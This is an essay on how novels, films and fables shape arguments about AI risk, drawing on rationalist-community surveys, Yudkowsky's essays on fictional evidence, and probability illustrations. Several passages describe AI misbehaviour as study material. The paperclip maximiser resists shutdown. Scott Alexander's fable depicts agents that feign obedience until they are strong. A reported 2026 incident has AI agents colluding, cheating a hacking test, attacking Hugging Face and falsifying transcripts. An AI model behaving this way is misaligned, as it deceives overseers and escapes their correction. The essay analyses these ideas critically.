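# Fiction and Games in Reasoning about AI Risk

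## How did novels and games come into arguments about AI risk?

People who argue about the dangers of advanced AI often refer to fiction. They compare a future AI to Skynet, the military computer that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films, to the benevolent Minds that run a spacefaring civilisation in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, or to the machine races of the video game series *Mass Effect*. Some writers use these comparisons to explain an idea, and others use them to support a prediction. Critics use them too, usually to suggest that the worry came from films.

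Novels were part of arguments about the danger of machines before computers existed. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler argued that people were building their own successors and would in time become the inferior race. He also wrote about this danger in his novel *Erewhon*. Musa Giuliano (2020), in *Echoes of myth and magic in the language of Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that Butler's call to destroy every machine, which may have been partly a joke, could have inspired the "Butlerian Jihad" in Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965), a crusade that ends in a galaxy-wide ban on thinking machines. Novels have since led some of their readers to become AI researchers.

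### The ideas in dispute

AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes catastrophe, including human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Much of the worry is about superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person. People might be unable to correct such a system once it began to act against them.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. A system that doesn't pursue those goals is misaligned, even if it doesn't hate anyone. AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to the subject, compares one form of the problem to the fable of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for without having thought through the consequences.

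Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as survival and resources. A machine built to cure diseases and one built to win at chess would both do worse at their tasks if someone switched them off, so each has a reason to prevent that, even if its designers never thought about survival.

The paperclip maximiser combines these ideas. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to spread the example, imagines a very capable AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, even though it has nothing against them, because switching it off would mean fewer paperclips. People are also made of matter that could become paperclips. This is a thought experiment with stated assumptions, not a forecast, so a reader who rejects the conclusion has to say which assumption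 fails. One might reject the assumption that the machine would take its instruction so literally. According to AISafety.info, some people think this kind of failure is less likely now that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, appear to understand what their users mean, though others disagree. A machine could understand what someone meant and still pursue something else.

Much of the early discussion of these ideas took place on LessWrong, a web forum that the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009. The rationalist community is the loose group of writers and readers around it who share an interest in reasoning well and correcting their own biases. *Open Thread Winter 2024/2025*, a general discussion page on the forum, directs newcomers to highlights from "the Sequences", Yudkowsky's long series of essays, then to a library of posts and to local meetups. AI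 is a large subject on the forum but not the only one. In a 2024 survey of LessWrong users, about 15% of those who gave a profession worked or studied in AI.

The Effective Altruism Forum serves a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Some of them have concluded that the answer is to focus on AI risk. According to *Data from the 2023 EA Forum user survey*, the site had 13,700 logged-in users over the year to September 2023, and perhaps 20,000 to 30,000 users in all. The movement overlaps with LessWrong's users. In 2023, 28% of the LessWrong users who answered the question called themselves effective altruists, and another 35% chose "sorta".

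### Four uses of a story

Stories enter these discussions in at least four ways, and much of the quarrel about fiction comes from mixing them up.

A writer may use a story to make a point more memorable while arguing for it separately. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and animals), did this in 1964. Musa Giuliano quotes him on "The Monkey's Paw", a tale in which a wish for £200 comes true but a son dies as a result. Wiener thought magic was dangerous because it is literal-minded and grants what you ask for, not what you intended. He expected machines that learn to be similarly literal-minded, because a machine set to play for victory under certain rules will pursue victory and nothing its owner forgot to mention.

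Fiction can also test the intuition that a rule is sensible. The First of Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics forbids robots to harm human beings. In his story "Liar!", as AISafety.info recounts it, a robot must hurt a person either by telling the truth or by hiding it, and the First Law gives no guidance on which to choose. Although the robot is fictional, one coherent case in which a rule gives no answer is enough to show that the rule is incomplete. The story doesn't show how often such cases would arise, or whether anyone will build machines that run on laws like these.

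People sometimes treat a story as evidence, and may not notice they are doing it. Max Harms, an alignment researcher and novelist, gives an embarrassing example in *Red Heart is Now Available* (written as Raelifin). At a party, he boldly and wrongly told a high-status stranger that the Disney corporation did not own Disney World. He had read this in a science-fiction novel a few years earlier, and remembered the claim but forgot that it was fictional. In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky named the wider error "generalising from fictional evidence", which means drawing conclusions from an invented event as if it had been observed.

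Finally, a story can draw people into the field. One reader thanked Harms for his Crystal novels, calling them a major reason for his concern about AI safety. They had helped him grasp the difference between more intelligence and a different kind of intelligence, and he went on to read Bostrom's work. Fiction has also led public figures to worry about technical problems, as when Ronald Reagan reportedly became concerned about computer security after watching the film *WarGames*. Coming to a subject this way is not necessarily a mistake, since a novel can introduce arguments that the reader later judges on their merits, but a reader who never examines those arguments has only the novel as evidence.

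### The community's own fiction

The best-known story to come out of the rationalist community contains very little about AI. Yudkowsky published *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR) in instalments between 2010 and 2015. It is fan fiction, free online, in which Harry, raised by a scientist, arrives at the school determined to investigate magic by experiment.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote one of the fuller accounts of what the book is supposed to do for its readers. He was a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund, and in *April 2019* (2019) he explained why the managers wanted to spend $28,000 on copies for the medallists of two mathematics olympiads. He argued that readers spend a long time following the thoughts of someone who forms a hypothesis, makes a prediction and drops the hypothesis if the prediction fails. He also argued that they learn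 real findings, from genetics to the psychology of bias, because the plot depends on them. In his view, the book also gives readers practice in treating the world as something they can understand, because Yudkowsky built the mysteries so that readers can solve them before the end. Habryka added that the characters care strongly about humanity's long-term future and act on it.

Habryka also wrote that a substantial number of the leading people in his community had entered it through HPMOR, including some of that round's grant recipients and some of the people choosing the grants. His testimony is useful because he was well placed to know, but it also means that the book had shaped several of the people judging it.

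A private donor eventually paid for the olympiad books. The plan to give copies to about 650 young people, at roughly $43 each, drew objections on the Effective Altruism Forum. One critic pointed out that nobody had shown HPMOR to work better than cheaper books about effective altruism, or than a link to a free talk by the philosopher Peter Singer. A defender of the plan doubted that the olympiads could have handed out those other books as prizes. In Russia, Mikhail Samin ran a crowdfunding campaign, by his account the most funded in the country's history, that paid to print 21,000 copies of HPMOR in three volumes each. Since December 2022, he and his colleagues have sent copies to olympiad winners. A supporter of such giveaways has claimed, explicitly as an anecdote, that almost everyone of Russian origin now working on AI safety got there because of HPMOR.

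Harms, the usual source for named individuals, lists Neel Nanda, Alex Turner and Mihály Bárász as AI researchers who have credited the book with a central part in bringing them to work on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future). In the same 2019 round of grants, the Long-Term Future Fund gave Turner $30,000 towards a doctoral thesis on limiting the side effects of AI systems. In his application, he used the thought experiment of a paperclip maximiser, asking how to build one that would make only a few thousand paperclips.

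Harms also says that HPMOR was "arguably" more important than the Sequences in building the rationalist community. In a footnote, he adds that he is personally sceptical of this and could see it going either way. He came to the field by stumbling on Yudkowsky's technical work, and when other people tell him how they got involved, he notices no clear lean towards the fiction.

His own *Crystal Society*, a novel about AI, is a more direct case. Its narrator is an artificial mind that shares one robot body with several others, each with its own goal, so the reader follows the reasoning of a mind with unfamiliar desires. Harms gave the book away. He reports that multiple people in AI safety have told him it alerted them to the risks and changed their lives. He has since written *Red Heart*, a thriller about a Chinese AI project.

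Some writers on AI risk were science fiction readers first. Harms grew up on *Dune* and became, in his words, "a transhumanist who spends all day thinking about superintelligence" (a transhumanist wants to use technology to extend human abilities). He describes Yudkowsky as highly influenced by science fiction too. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, popularised the "singularity", the idea that machines more intelligent than people would end the human era. He argued for it in an essay as well as in his fiction. Musa Giuliano describes Asimov as a guiding figure for many earlier researchers.

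Older stories also belong to this history. Marvin Minsky and Joel Moses, both of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the historian Pamela McCorduck that, by family tradition, they descended from the rabbi of Prague who, in legend, made a man of clay called the golem. They doubted that the belief had much influence on them. According to a scholar whom Musa Giuliano cites, the early versions of the legend included no danger of the golem escaping control, and storytellers added it later as attitudes to science shifted. Stories and attitudes to science therefore influence each other, and earlier fears about science may have partly shaped a legend that now seems to anticipate a modern fear.

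### How many people arrived through fiction?

LessWrong users have surveyed each other in most years since 2009, and the survey includes a question about how people found the site. HPMOR is usually the most common answer. The table compares it with *Slate Star Codex*, Scott Alexander's blog, which continues as *Astral Codex Ten*.

| Respondents | Number naming HPMOR | Share naming HPMOR | Share naming *Slate Star Codex* |
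|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, everyone | 149 | 28.5% | 16.3% |
| 2023, in the community five years or less | 65 | 21.5% | 18.5% |
| 2024, everyone | 57 | 21.9% | 17.3% |
| 2024, in the community one year or less | 8 | 19.0% | 21.4% |

HPMOR was still bringing people in almost a decade after Yudkowsky finished it, although the newest arrivals in 2024 numbered only 42, and the blog brought in one more of them than the book did. An older anecdote also suggests that the book drew many people in. At a 2014 reunion of the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, some attendees looked for a question that would split the participants in half. The first one that worked was whether they were there because of HPMOR.

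HPMOR matters much less among effective altruists. In their 2024 survey, respondents had most often first heard of the movement from another person (17.9%), followed by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (15.8%). Of the 111 respondents introduced by a particular book, about five named HPMOR, while nearly 30% named *Doing Good Better* by the philosopher William MacAskill. This somewhat undercounts HPMOR, because other respondents mentioned it while crediting LessWrong. Even so, the claim that fiction built "the AI safety community" fits some parts of that community better than others.

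All of these numbers have limitations. Only 279 people answered the LessWrong survey in 2024, against 3,083 in 2016, and people who fill in a long questionnaire about a forum presumably like it. Those who read HPMOR, looked at LessWrong and left are not counted. Habryka put the book's readership in the hundreds of thousands at least, so most readers probably never joined anything. The question was also about how respondents found the website, and a person can find LessWrong through a novel and become worried about AI three years later because of a technical paper, or never become worried at all.

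Readers might have come to the same ideas without the fiction. Harms raises this objection to his own account, suggesting that the same inborn disposition may explain both his enjoyment of *Dune* and his transhumanism, and that the novel may have had no effect. Similarly, a teenager who enjoys hundreds of thousands of words about a boy testing hypotheses might have found LessWrong anyway.

Classifying how people came to this work involves judgement. In late 2020, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, surveyed about 200 people by invitation only, most of them involved or interested in work on the long-term future. If someone's friend mentioned HPMOR in passing, and that person loved it and ended up spending a lot of time on LessWrong, the analyst counted them as having come through the book, not the friend. That is defensible, but the opposite choice would have given fiction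 a lower count from the same responses.

Memory and vanity could lead people to overstate or understate a novel's influence on them. Some may credit a novel they loved at sixteen because it makes a better origin story than finding the idea through a search engine. Others may leave the novel out and credit a scientific paper because they want to be taken seriously.

In recent surveys, HPMOR was the most common or second most common single route to LessWrong that respondents named, and some of the people who arrived that way now do research on AI. The surveys don't measure how many people changed their minds about AI because of a story. The olympiad giveaways could have produced better evidence if the organisers had chosen at random which medallists got a copy and then asked both groups, some years later, what they were working on.

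Yudkowsky published his warning about fictional evidence in 2007 and began HPMOR three years later. The two do not strictly contradict each other, because a writer can use a novel to teach and recruit without offering its events as proof. But readers then have to keep these uses separate, and Harms, who thinks about this more than most, could not do so with Disney World. The subject makes this harder. Habryka wrote in 2019 that the arguments for AI risk are difficult to test with experiments, and people with few observed cases to reason from have little to weigh against an invented one. A short AISafety.info article discusses about ten films, fables and robot stories, and ends with a request that readers treat them as illustrations, not arguments.

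## When is it a mistake to argue from a story?

People can agree that a film is only an illustration and still let it change what they expect. Yudkowsky's *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) tries to explain how. When he brought up advanced AI, more than half the time people first responded by mentioning a film or Asimov's robots. They didn't believe the films, but some of them defended the comparison as a reasonable place to start, since science-fiction writers have already put some thought into the future and it seems wasteful to ignore it. Yudkowsky thinks starting from fiction is a mistake even when nobody believes anything false, and he gives several reasons, some better than others.

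### Yudkowsky's case against stories

Forecasters who are unsure what will happen can list the possibilities and say how likely each one is, but a novelist has to pick one, so the story contains no probabilities. Yudkowsky shows this with a parody in which a hero boards an alien ship carrying a weapon that is 30% likely to be a titanium sword, 20% likely to be a crowbar and 45% likely to be a black discus from Stonehenge. Characters can be unsure, but the author still has to decide what happens. Choosing at random doesn't solve this. If an author believes the stock market has a 60% chance of rising and rolls a die that makes it fall, the reader learns only that it fell.

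A story also draws attention to one possibility before anyone has a reason to single it out. Yudkowsky's example is the future of *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in capsules. He calls this a 100-bit proposition. One bit of evidence halves the number of equally likely possibilities, so finding the right one among 2<sup>100</sup> takes 100 bits. After 98 bits only four possibilities remain, each with a one in four chance, and five more bits in favour of one of them would take it above 90%. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed to narrow the possibilities to the last few. A person who begins by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* is treating it as one of those few without having that evidence.

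Starting from a film also settles what the discussion will be about. *The Matrix* brings to mind robot armies that defeat humanity after a long struggle, so people ask who would win and who ought to. They are less likely to ask how many kinds of mind an AI could have, how much depends on the way people build the first systems, or whether anyone can predict what something smarter than themselves will do. Journalists unintentionally narrowed the discussion in this way when they asked Yudkowsky whether the future would be like the film *2001* or the film *A.I.*, leaving out the possibility that it would resemble neither.

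Yudkowsky thinks viewers treat films rather like the history of another place. When he asks people to suppose that someone builds a very intelligent AI, they reply that this led to nuclear war in the *Terminator* films, in the tone of someone recalling the fall of an Italian city-state. They don't treat the films as prophecy, since nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of that war.

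Yudkowsky caught himself making this mistake. In a discussion about how machine intelligence might grow, someone said that Vinge didn't seem to expect much from brain-computer interfaces, citing Tunç Blumenthal, who is the most advanced of the travellers in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* but doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware and was crippled. Then he realised that he was using a fictional character's condition to defend a claim about technology. He could legitimately have said that Vinge chose to write the character as crippled, for reasons that may or may not have reflected Vinge's own forecast. That deserves a little weight because it is about a real person's decision. Yudkowsky made the mistake even though both people knew the book was a novel and he had the plot right.

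He thinks the worst effect is that other people's imagination replaces one's own. He borrows an example from Robert Pirsig's *Zen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*, in which a student can't write about the town of Bozeman because she is trying to remember things she has heard about it and hasn't realized she could look at the town herself.

Anyone can check that novels don't include probabilities. Yudkowsky supports his psychological claims about memory and attention mostly with anecdotes, plus a brief appeal to research on priming, in which a glimpse of a word shifts a later judgement. Some well-known priming experiments have since failed to replicate. The arithmetic in the argument about bits is sound, but the argument applies fully only if the author picked the premise roughly at random. A writer who knows the subject may have already ruled out some of the possibilities.

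### Which futures make good stories

Fiction errs in some predictable directions. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom asks when his readers last saw a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and no other civilisation to replace it. Few people make such films because they would be dull.

He argues that if films, television and novels shape people's sense of which futures are realistic, people will overrate the futures that make good stories, because those seem familiar. He calls this the good-story bias and says it could be quite powerful. He doesn't measure it, and he describes the research on risk perception as messy.

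Bostrom recommends that people who suspect they have this bias become less confident in dramatic hypotheses, such as human heroes repelling an invasion of robot warriors, and more confident in boring ones, such as sudden extinction. This correction moves probability from some catastrophes to others, and he thinks it might raise the total probability of catastrophe.

Other distortions come from the craft of writing. Yudkowsky's essay refers readers to a 2006 post by the economist Robin Hanson, which shares a list of science fiction's biases by the physicist and novelist John Cramer. A technology that can do anything spoils the suspense. The future has to resemble the present closely enough for readers to follow it. A novel concentrates on a few people, although a real technological revolution involves thousands. Characters also can't be much more intelligent than their author, a serious handicap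 in stories about greater intelligence. Cramer thought science-fiction writers had a poor record as prophets, but he was giving reasons to expect failure, and Hanson said he would like to see a more detailed analysis. For AI, most of these pressures lead writers to portray machines as weaker and more human than real ones might be.

*Contagion*, a 2011 film about a pandemic, can be roughly checked against the real pandemic that followed nine years later. *Beware the science fiction bias in predictions of the future*, a forum post, compares the two. The film-makers consulted someone who had helped to eradicate smallpox, but their virus still kills 25–30% of the people it infects, in every age group, within 48 hours. In the real pandemic, by the post's figures, the fatality rate for people under 70 was between 0.005% and 1%, and death usually came at least two weeks after exposure.

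This is less damaging to fiction than it looks. The film-makers exaggerated nearly everything that makes a pandemic frightening, but their premise was sound. A viewer who learned only that a new virus could spread around the world in months and close cities would have been better prepared in 2020 than one who dismissed the subject as a film plot.

The post ends by suggesting that readers be a little more sceptical of a prediction if it sounds like the plot of a successful film or book, would mean living in interesting times if it came true, and promises something in the next three or four decades. A forecast in 1961 that people would walk on the Moon by the end of the decade would have met all three conditions, and it would have been right.

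The economist Simon Kuznets used to say that science-fiction writers had come closest to an accurate forecast of progress, according to the economic historian Robert Fogel, quoted in Econlib (2006). Kuznets said that economists in 1850, and again at the end of the century, thought recent progress had been too great to continue. But Fogel was recalling another man's remark, and the quotation includes no list of the writers or count of their failures. People remember successful predictions, such as Jules Verne sending men to the Moon, and forget failed ones, such as starship crews navigating by slide rule.

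In *The Economics of Science Fiction*, Hanson suggests that academics avoid the more distant future because they don't want to be confused with the wishful thinkers who dominate it. Most discussion of it therefore takes place in science fiction, and the writers of "hard" science fiction try to keep it realistic. Where this is true, a reader who refuses to learn from stories may have nothing else to read about the distant future.

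### Two illustrations with invented numbers

Take a story with five details. A company builds an AI far more capable than any other, the AI hides its aims, it copies itself onto outside computers, it gains control of weapons, and people fight it for years before they lose. Suppose that each detail is 70% likely, given that the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole story is then

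0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17

or about 17%. A reader could find every step likely and still be holding a story that probably won't happen.

The 17% figure is the probability of the complete story. The first detail is still 70% likely, so a critic who shows that the long war is implausible has not refuted the events before it. The ending may also be more likely than 17%, because other stories could lead to it. If three mutually exclusive stories share an ending and each is 17% likely, the ending is about 50% likely.

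The other example concerns how much a story's existence should count as evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that a very capable AI would resist being switched off, then finds a novel with that premise. The novel should raise that probability only to the extent that it was more likely to be written if the premise is true. Writers choose premises largely because they are exciting, and would often have written the same book either way, so suppose the novel was only 1.1 times as likely if the premise is true as if it is false. Multiplying the original odds of 5 to 95 by 1.1 gives 5.5 to 95, or a probability of about 5.5%.

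The novel would bring this reader to even odds only if it were 19 times more likely to exist if the premise were true than if it were false. Many weak pieces of evidence can add up, and ten independent novels would raise the probability to about 12%. But novelists read one another, and ten books that all derive from one earlier book provide little more evidence than that book alone.

### Why detail persuades

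The five-detail calculation matters because people often judge a combination of events to be more probable than one of those events alone, as Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. This error is called the conjunction fallacy. A and B together can't be more probable than A alone, because A happens in every case in which both happen.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's best-known example is about an invented woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who studied philosophy and cared about social justice as a student. The two psychologists asked 142 students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the combination. Feminism fitted the description, and the students seem to have judged how well each answer resembled Linda instead of how many ways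 it could be true.

Critics have replied that the students may have understood the question differently. When "bank teller" stands next to "bank teller and feminist", it can suggest a bank teller who isn't a feminist. "Probable" can also mean something like "plausible" in ordinary speech. Tversky and Kahneman themselves found that people make the error much less often when asked how many out of 100 people fit each description.

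Yudkowsky's *Conjunction Fallacy* (2007) describes an experiment that avoids the worry about wording, because participants only had to try to win $25. They chose a sequence of colours and would win if it appeared in repeated rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green in front. Any series of rolls that contains the longer sequence also contains the shorter one, so the shorter one is the better bet. Of 125 students, 65% chose the longer one, perhaps because the extra green made it look more typical of a mostly green die.

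Professional forecasters made a similar error about world politics. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 analysts at an international congress on forecasting. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and that suspension. The geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few high answers, was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. Adding an event cannot raise the probability, but the estimate for both events was more than three times as high.

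No analyst saw both statements, so none contradicted himself. Some of Yudkowsky's readers have pointed out that this allows a kinder explanation. The analysts who read about Poland had learned of a way relations might break down, and the others may not have thought of it. Anyone who notices a new way an outcome could happen should raise their estimate of its probability. On this account, the analysts who saw only the bare statement were at fault for failing to imagine that possibility.

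A scenario can remind people of a cause they had overlooked. They should then raise their estimate for the outcome in general to at least the probability they give the scenario. It is a mistake to find the invasion-and-suspension story convincing but still think a suspension from any cause very unlikely. Someone makes the same mistake if they find a novel about an AI catastrophe plausible but rate catastrophe in general as less likely than the novel's plot.

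Yudkowsky's *Burdensome Details* (2007) recommends asking where each detail came from. If a futurist predicts that a development will begin in China and lead to an arms race, how do they know it will begin in China? They may have an answer, but if they don't, the prediction is better without that detail.

### Insight without much evidence

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and long-standing contributor to LessWrong, accepted that fiction can't provide much evidence. But in *Fictional Evidence vs. Fictional Insight* (2010), he argued that fiction can provide insight, a point he thought Yudkowsky had left out. He said that Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* had given him several insights that greatly influenced his life.

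Dai explains the difference by imagining a reasoner with unlimited computing power. It would already have considered every hypothesis and worked out everything that follows from its knowledge, so it would have no use for insight. People lack the time and ability to do this, so they can know all the premises of a conclusion for years without drawing it. One main form of insight, for Dai, is a hypothesis that someone had never considered but should have given more than a negligible prior probability (its probability before the evidence comes in).

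This amends the argument about bits. Yudkowsky is right that attention to a possibility isn't evidence for it, but people can't test a hypothesis against the evidence until someone has thought of it. A novel that introduces a reader to the right hypothesis has therefore helped, even if the author found it by luck.

A useless hypothesis can feel just as illuminating as a useful one. Dai asked whether people could learn to pick out the insights, and the comments on his post include both successes and failures. One reader got the idea of an efficient goal-pursuing agent partly from the T-1000, the robot assassin in *Terminator 2*, without accepting the film's events as realistic. The reader noted that a machine this capable would have killed its target as soon as it had a clear line of sight, and that it fails only because the plot requires it. Another reader remembered that George Orwell's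 *1984* had seemed to offer an amazingly useful perspective, but decided much later that it had mostly caused paranoia.

An insight drawn from a story can also be wrong. A later commenter rejected one of Dai's lessons, arguing that even if the best computer-security experts spent a thousand years redesigning every machine, they couldn't stop a superintelligence, because it could persuade people instead. Both are claims about the world, and Vinge's plot can't settle which is right.

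One participant questioned looking for hypotheses in novels, saying that in a sane world people would ask directly what could happen instead of which setting would be entertaining, and contrasted *Terminator* with the paperclip maximiser. The other person in the exchange agreed about the ideal, but said that most readers would never have met these ideas if they had waited for serious studies. That defence is weaker now than it was in 2010, because readers curious about AI risk can go straight to the technical work.

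### Stories as moral arguments

Yudkowsky doesn't reject fiction as a form of argument either. His *(Moral) Truth in Fiction?* (2009) defends *Three Worlds Collide*, his story about humans who meet two alien species with very different moralities. An anonymous reader had noticed agreeing with him more after reading it, and took this as a sign of manipulation. Hanson objected more generally that people's moral views are inconsistent, so a good writer can change them by choosing which dilemmas readers face and in what order. He saw no reason to expect Yudkowsky's choices to lead to better beliefs than any other novelist's, and preferred philosophers who argue explicitly.

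Yudkowsky replied that he had published explicit arguments first, and that he had made the aliens' case as attractive as he could even though he opposed it. Hanson was unmoved, because he thought a story could persuade by stealth just as easily when the arguments had been published elsewhere. One commenter thought the story wasn't even-handed, because the ending in which the aliens get their way was short and dull, while the other ending had all the interesting parts.

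Yudkowsky's main defence is that fiction can communicate an experience. He gives *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, Harriet Beecher Stowe's novel against slavery, as an example of a story that was a valid argument as well as a persuasive one. Moral judgement depends partly on people's ability to feel what others feel, and a reader who imagines a mother losing her child is using that ability. He adds that if enslaved people had had no experiences, the book would have been a lie in a deeper sense than being fiction.

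That condition matters because it makes the argument depend on facts outside the novel. Enslaved people suffered, and slave owners did break up families. Stowe evidently understood this, since she published *A Key to Uncle Tom's Cabin* in 1853 to document the real cases behind the novel. Another commenter observed that conveying experience may require a narrative, but the narrative doesn't have to be fictional. The autobiography of a person who escaped from slavery lets readers share the experience and is also testimony that it happened.

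Yudkowsky also claims that abstract argument is easier to abuse than fiction. Asserting that slavery is good for the slave takes a few words, while writing a believable story in which it is takes much more effort. But he supplies a good counterexample himself. In a well-known debate about whether it is worse to torture one person or to let an unimaginably large number of people each get a dust speck in the eye, someone argued against the torture by writing a story about the victim. Yudkowsky answered that the fair reply would be an equally unimaginable number of stories about dust specks. He tried to send about a thousand lines reading "DUST SPECK" to the mailing list, but the software blocked the message. Fiction can make one person's suffering vivid but can't do the same for an enormous number of people, so it tends to favour the side that has a protagonist.

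He was much less comfortable with long stories about the future. He wrote that warning readers about the fallacy doesn't stop them from committing it, and that a story has to be specific where an honest forecast would be uncertain. This is consistent with his defence of Stowe, because whether it is wrong to take a child from its mother doesn't depend on how often anyone does it, while a forecast about AI depends heavily on how often, and under what conditions, a thing happens.

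### Can novels teach as thought experiments do?

Philosophers have a version of this dispute that concerns realistic novels more than science fiction. In *The Moral Psychology of Fiction*, Currie asks how people can learn from fiction, as most think they do, when most fiction is false and readers generally know that it is. They can't be learning simply by believing what they read.

The philosopher Noël Carroll has defended the view that a novel works like a long thought experiment. He points out that philosophers constantly use invented cases to test ideas, and nobody minds that the cases never happened. If half a page about an imaginary promise can reveal a gap in someone's idea of what promises require, a novel about a difficult promise could too. The reader learns about their own concepts, so no observation is needed.

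Jerome Stolnitz, a sceptic about learning from art, thought the lessons people draw from it are trivial. *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, teaches that pride and prejudice can keep attractive people apart, which hardly anyone needs a novel to learn. *Truth from fiction* (2010), a post on the blog Rationally Speaking, discusses a bolder claim by the critic James Wood, who credits the novel with "extraordinary empirical insight" into marriage. The word "empirical" is difficult here because, even if a novelist has observed many marriages, the reader can't tell from the book which scenes report what the novelist saw and which were invented for the plot. The feeling that a scene rings true mostly shows that it agrees with what the reader already believed.

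Novels also differ from good thought experiments in a way that makes Carroll's comparison less helpful for forecasting. Philosophers try to state the assumptions of a thought experiment and to include few that the argument doesn't need. A novelist makes thousands of choices, most of them for character or suspense, and readers can't easily tell which ones the conclusion depends on. Even very good thought experiments have limits. Einstein used them to expose a conflict between the physical theories of his day, but physicists needed observations to find out whether his replacement was correct.

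### What a story can and can't supply

A story can supply a new hypothesis, as Dai says. It can also refute a claim that something is inconceivable or that a rule covers every case, as Asimov's "Liar!" did for the First Law. The refutation works only if the case is coherent, because writing that a mathematician squared the circle doesn't make it possible.

A story may also record its author's considered opinion, whose value depends on how much the author knows about the subject. But readers can't separate that opinion from what the plot required, as the argument over Tunç Blumenthal showed. When the author has also written an essay on the subject, as Vinge did about the singularity, the essay is a better guide to the author's views.

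A story cannot show how often something happens in the real world. If nine out of ten films about robots include a rebellion, that is only a fact about films. A story also cannot establish that one thing causes another, because the author decides what happens. A novelist can make kindness turn a machine loyal in one book and treacherous in the next without testing either effect.

People who plan for governments have reached similar conclusions from practice. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020), a paper on using fiction to think about security and technology, advises planners to state openly which ideas they took from fiction and to bring in experts. It warns them not to fix on one scenario, leave its assumptions unstated or generalise hastily. A simple way to follow this advice is to list the premises separately from the story and ask what supports each one.

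### Nicholas Decker in Hell

A fable from 2026 is a good test case because its author used it to answer an argument about AI. Nicholas Decker, an economics blogger, had criticised AI 2040, whose proposals include pausing AI development at a high level and using the AI available then to study alignment before going further. Decker doubted there was anything deep to study in advance. He compared alignment to aviation safety, where engineers have no grand theory of crashes. They discover metal fatigue, require inspections, test for other faults and deal with each problem in turn. He expected alignment to happen by default.

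Scott Alexander replied with a fable about whether this plan would work on Decker himself. Decker falls into Hell, where he is enslaved by demons who are slow and mostly less intelligent than he is. They beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape, so he learns to do neither. About 10,000 demons then plan to create ten million human slaves with superhuman strength, and Decker asks what will prevent a revolt. One demon says they will beat any slave who causes a problem, as they always have. A duke who dislikes armchair theorising says he will work out how to control strong slaves once he has some. A scholar says he will make slave traders buy insurance. When Decker suggests that slaves might obey while they are weak and revolt when they are strong, the scholar hits him and announces that Decker no longer wants to revolt.

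Alexander assumes that Decker wants freedom before the first beating and still wants it after the last. He also assumes that Decker understands his position, knows his power will grow, and can hide what he thinks. Readers accept all this without argument because Decker is human and they would feel the same.

The reasoning can be stated without the demons. An overseer sees an agent behave well while the overseer can punish it. A loyal agent would behave well, but so would a disloyal agent that understood its position and expected to be stronger later. If the two would behave identically, good behaviour is equally likely from either, so the overseer can't use it to tell them apart. In the terms of the earlier illustration, the ratio is 1 and the probability doesn't change.

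This part holds without the story. It shows that correcting mistakes as they appear isn't enough to control some possible agents, and it identifies a flaw in the demons' reasoning that real people could share. It doesn't show that AI systems are or will become such agents. If they resemble aeroplanes, Decker's plan is sensible, because an aeroplane with a cracked engine doesn't hide the crack from the inspector.

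Alexander knows this and turns to a real event. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately on a test of hacking ability began communicating on a shared message board. They agreed to cheat, and many of them joined an attack on the company Hugging Face to find out how the test was scoring them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found 96 agents with falsified transcripts. The agents had already gone through alignment training. Because this event really happened, we can generalise from it, and it is evidence against the comparison with aeroplanes in a way that fictional demons are not.

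The incident supports only some of the fable's premises. The agents considered how to deceive the scorer but made little effort to hide from people, and they never discussed escaping to unmonitored computers. Alexander says that the full situation in Hell would also require more persistent tasks and greater awareness and abilities. In a footnote, he mentions research suggesting that misbehaviour learned in this kind of training doesn't immediately spread to other settings, which he thinks makes the incident slightly weaker evidence.

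The fable also leaves out methods that real developers have. They can copy a system, place the copies in staged situations where misbehaviour appears safe, and study its internal workings. These methods are no guarantee, since a capable system might recognise the staging. But a reader who judges Decker's proposal by the demons' performance is judging a weaker version of it.

The story's most important stipulation is that the scholar's club changes Decker's behaviour but not his wishes. The scholar is funny because readers know this, and they know it because Alexander wrote it that way. Training an AI system changes the internal parameters that produce its behaviour, so it might remove an unwanted aim, or it might teach the system not to get caught. Alexander admits that nobody understands this in detail, and compares it to punishing a child for stealing biscuits, which may teach the child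 honesty or stealth. He could as easily have written a version in which the beating worked and Decker no longer wanted to leave.

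## Does it matter that AI risk resembles science fiction?

In March 2021, the podcast *The Weeds* played a clip from *Terminator 2*, and Matthew Yglesias asked his guest Kelsey Piper, a journalist who writes about AI risk, whether that sort of thing was "for real". Piper said AI risk didn't look much like *Terminator*, and she found the idea of robots developing a "deep loathing for humanity" ridiculous. She thought such films had damaged work on the real problem, because anyone who pictured them would find the worry ridiculous too.

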